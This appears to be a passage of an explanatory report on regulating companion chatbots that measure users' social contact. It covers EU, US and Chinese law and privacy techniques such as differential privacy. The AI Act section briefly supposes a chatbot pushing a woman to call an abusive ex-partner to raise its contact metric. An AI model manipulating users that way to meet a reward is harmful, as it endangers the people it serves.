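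The proposal would still restrict the use of sensitive data. The Council's text allows some use of such data to develop and operate AI systems, and adds safeguards to the Commission's version. The Commission's version was meant for sensitive data that end up in an AI system despite efforts to keep them out, so it is a poor fit for a system that collects location and call records on purpose. An earlier draft would also have changed how the law treats sensitive data, but the Commission dropped that change, to the relief of the chair of the EU's data protection board (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

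The Council would also add an Article 25a on data in which codes replace names. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same records could be personal data for the company that holds the key to the codes but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A chatbot company might then pass coded contact records to an analytics firm that had no GDPR duties towards the people in them. Codes are weak protection for this kind of data because a person's routine can be enough to identify them, as with the students mentioned earlier.

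Companies would probably still need consent to collect data from phone sensors. A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent before a company reads information from someone's device, unless the service the person asked for strictly needs it. The Council would keep that rule but add exceptions for purposes such as audience measurement and security. Summaries of the Council's text do not list training a chatbot on users' friendships among these purposes.

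#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban could cover a chatbot that pushed a woman to ring an abusive former partner to raise her contact hours. It probably would not cover one that persuaded a man to count a trip to the launderette as social contact, because the harm is too small. The European Commission's 2025 guidance accepts that a system can learn to manipulate people during training without anyone intending it, so a developer could not rely on good intentions as a defence. The Act also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not list loneliness, and it is unclear whether loneliness would count as a social situation.

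The Act's rules on emotion recognition cover systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. The Act bans these systems in workplaces and schools, with medical and safety exceptions, and treats them as high-risk elsewhere. Software that estimated loneliness from the pitch of someone's voice could therefore be high-risk. A model that made the same estimate from typed messages would not count as emotion recognition, and neither would a detector that logs only the times when people are talking. Clubic's *EDRi* reports that amendments already in force postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date applies to emotion recognition.

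### American state laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and federal health privacy rules cover doctors, hospitals and insurers but usually not companion apps. Some states have filled part of the gap.

Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since 2024, covers information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health. This includes health information inferred from other kinds of data, and precise location that could show someone trying to get health services. A company needs consent to collect such data beyond what it needs to provide the service the person asked for, and it can't get that consent through general terms of use. People can sue companies that violate the law. A company that estimated loneliness or depression from phone data would probably fall under this law. In Illinois, a company must obtain a written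 release before it collects a voiceprint, so the maker of a wearable recorder that learned to recognise the voices of the user's friends would need a release from each friend.

State laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with safety and disclosure. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. California's, in force since January 2026, also requires a suicide protocol, and requires operators to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. Neither law requires operators to measure users' contact with other people. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that other state legislatures have passed similar laws. An article on the legal website Just Security argues for more proactive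 rules, ideally at the federal level.

### China's rules on companion services

China regulates displacement more directly. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them article by article. Providers may not cater to users so much that it causes emotional dependence and damages their real relationships, or design a service to replace social interaction. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14.

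The Measures are less clear than the news coverage suggests about whether providers must detect dependence. Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, wrote that platforms must detect emotional distress and limit excessive use. According to a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), providers must promptly identify safety risks to users, subject to protecting their privacy, and be able to warn about over-dependence. When a provider finds that a user shows signs of over-dependence or addiction, it must remind them with a pop-up or similar notice that the content comes from AI. It must also give any user who continues for more than two hours a reminder about the time.

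The December 2025 draft went further and would have required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, according to the text in Huanqiu's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025). The final version has no such clause. It still assumes some detection, because the duty to show the pop-up begins only when the provider finds signs of dependence. A company that looks less carefully will therefore have to give fewer warnings.

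The Measures forbid providers to train models on sensitive personal information from users' interactions without separate consent, unless another law allows it. The draft would have applied this rule to all interaction data. China's general privacy law treats a person's movements as sensitive, so a developer would also need separate consent to reward contact measured by location. Providers must collect certain information at registration, including the details of a guardian or emergency contact, who may not want to be in the company's records.

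The Measures exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, so they could miss cases where people ask a chatbot for help instead of a relative or colleague. Fines run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000). Regulators can also suspend a service, which is a greater threat to a large company.

### Detecting dependence with less data

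A duty to detect dependence can conflict with a duty to collect little data. A company can satisfy the two-hour rule using only session length, which it already has. But the deactivation trial suggested that time spent may be a poor guide to dependence. To identify dependent users accurately, a company might ask users about their friends, their sleep and how they feel when they can't log on. In the EU, the answers would probably count as health data, which would require explicit consent, and the most dependent users might refuse.

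In the Chinese law article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticize the Measures for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and propose adding mental state. An anxious 30-year-old may well need more protection than a contented 70-year-old, but the provider would have to find out who is anxious. Asking users directly, with a clear option not to answer, would intrude less than inferring anxiety from their messages or movements.

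Suicide protocols conflict less with privacy because the evidence is usually in the message the user has just sent. To detect dependence, the company would have to collect information about the rest of the user's life.

### Technical protections

The simplest way for a developer to learn less about each person is to process data on the phone. Software could turn a day's sound or location data into one figure, such as 2.5 hours with other people, then delete the raw data and send only the figure. The company would never hold a map of anyone's movements. But it would have more trouble finding mistakes, such as counting a spoken chat with a competitor's chatbot as time with other people, because nobody could check the sound. For testing, it would need a separate group of volunteers who agreed to share raw data.

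Keeping data only briefly limits the damage from a leak or a court order. A company could delete raw data within a day and each person's weekly figures when a trial ends. It could not then rerun the analysis if someone later found an error, so it should decide on the analysis before the trial starts.

Aggregation means that the developer sees only totals or averages. Phones can do this by sharing random numbers with each other. Suppose Ben's phone and Clara's phone share the random number 17. Ben's adds it to his 6 hours and sends 23, and Clara's subtracts it from her 9 hours and sends −8. The developer adds the two and gets the correct total of 15 hours, without learning either person's figure. With thousands of phones, each shares such numbers with many others.

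Averages can still reveal one person's data. Suppose 1,400 users average exactly 10 hours of offline social activity, a total of 14,000 hours. One user leaves, and the remaining 1,399 average 10.0043 hours, so their total is 13,996. Anyone who sees both averages and knows the group sizes can work out that the person who left had 4 hours.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to whatever the company publishes or uses. It requires that, for any two sets of data that differ only in one person's entry, the chance of getting any given result from one set is at most e^ε times the chance of getting it from the other. The privacy parameter, ε (epsilon), limits how much one person's data can affect the result, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 1, the chance can change by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7.

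A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero, whose spread depends on its scale:

noise scale = the most that one person can change the result / ε

If the developer caps weekly hours at 40, one person's figure can change by at most 40 hours. With ε = 1, the noise added for differential privacy then has a scale of 40 hours. One person can change the average of 1,400 people by at most 40 / 1,400 hours, so the noise added to that average has a scale of about 0.03 hours.

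| With hours capped at 40 and ε = 1 | Noise scale | Half the time, the noise is larger than |
|---|---|---|
| One person's weekly hours | 40 hours | 28 hours |
| The average of 1,400 people | 0.03 hours | 0.02 hours |

With the added noise, a man who spent 6 hours with friends might appear to have spent 34, or minus 22. Nobody could learn much about him from that figure, and it would be almost useless as a reward for the chatbot's replies to him. But the noise makes practically no difference when comparing the averages for two versions, because ordinary variation already gives the average of 1,400 people a standard error of about 0.38 hours, using the earlier standard deviation of 14.1 for recorded hours.

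If users don't trust the company to add the noise, each phone would have to add noise with a scale of 40 hours before sending its figure. The developer would then need nearly 24,000 people per group instead of 1,400 for the same comparison, or about 17 times as many.

Repeated releases also weaken privacy. If the company releases an average every week for a year, each with ε = 1, the guarantee over the year weakens to as much as ε = 52, which is no protection. To keep the total at 1 by dividing it among the weeks, the noise in each weekly average would need a scale of about 1.5 hours, as large as the whole effect the developer was trying to detect. More refined accounting reduces the noise needed, but releasing one average at the end of a trial is better than releasing 52 during it. The cap also hides some changes. The woman in a full house, with 45 hours a week, would count as 40, and the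 developer wouldn't notice if she dropped to 41.

Differential privacy protects bystanders less than users. It hides whether any one user's record is in the data, but a friend who never signed up may appear in five users' records. For her, the factor of 2.7 can rise to e⁵, or about 148. Differential privacy also protects only the output, so a company that adds the noise itself still holds everyone's real figures beforehand.

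### Whether to measure at all

People who favour measuring users' social contact can point out that training for engagement already affects how people spend their time. If some of that time is taken from friends, the most isolated users have the least to spare. A company that doesn't measure contact can't find out whether this is happening, and it may find privacy a convenient reason not to measure. They can add that a drug maker would not be excused for failing to record side effects because it wanted to protect patients' confidentiality.

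The opposing view is that a company should not monitor people's friendships in order to protect them. Friends don't usually expect a business to count their visits, and people who know they are being counted may start to treat a visit differently. The company also profits from users' attention, so it is hard to trust it to protect the relationships that compete for that attention. A buyer, a court or a thief may later get records that it collected with good intentions. A less intrusive option is to stop training on engagement. A company could do that immediately without knowing who anybody's friends are, though it would then have no way of telling whether users' contact with friends recovered.

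The two sides are closer on short trials than on permanent tracking. A trial with 1,400 paid volunteers per group, run by an outside body and limited to each person's weekly total of social hours, could detect a loss of an hour and a half a week while collecting little information about anyone's friends. They disagree more when the effects are smaller. Detecting a difference of nine minutes a week between two versions would require about 140,000 people per group, and someone who thinks such a loss matters across a hundred million users has a reason to want tracking on that scale. Permanently tracking every user and basing rewards on each person's weekly total is much harder to defend, because it intrudes most on users and bystanders and the rewards would be mostly noise.
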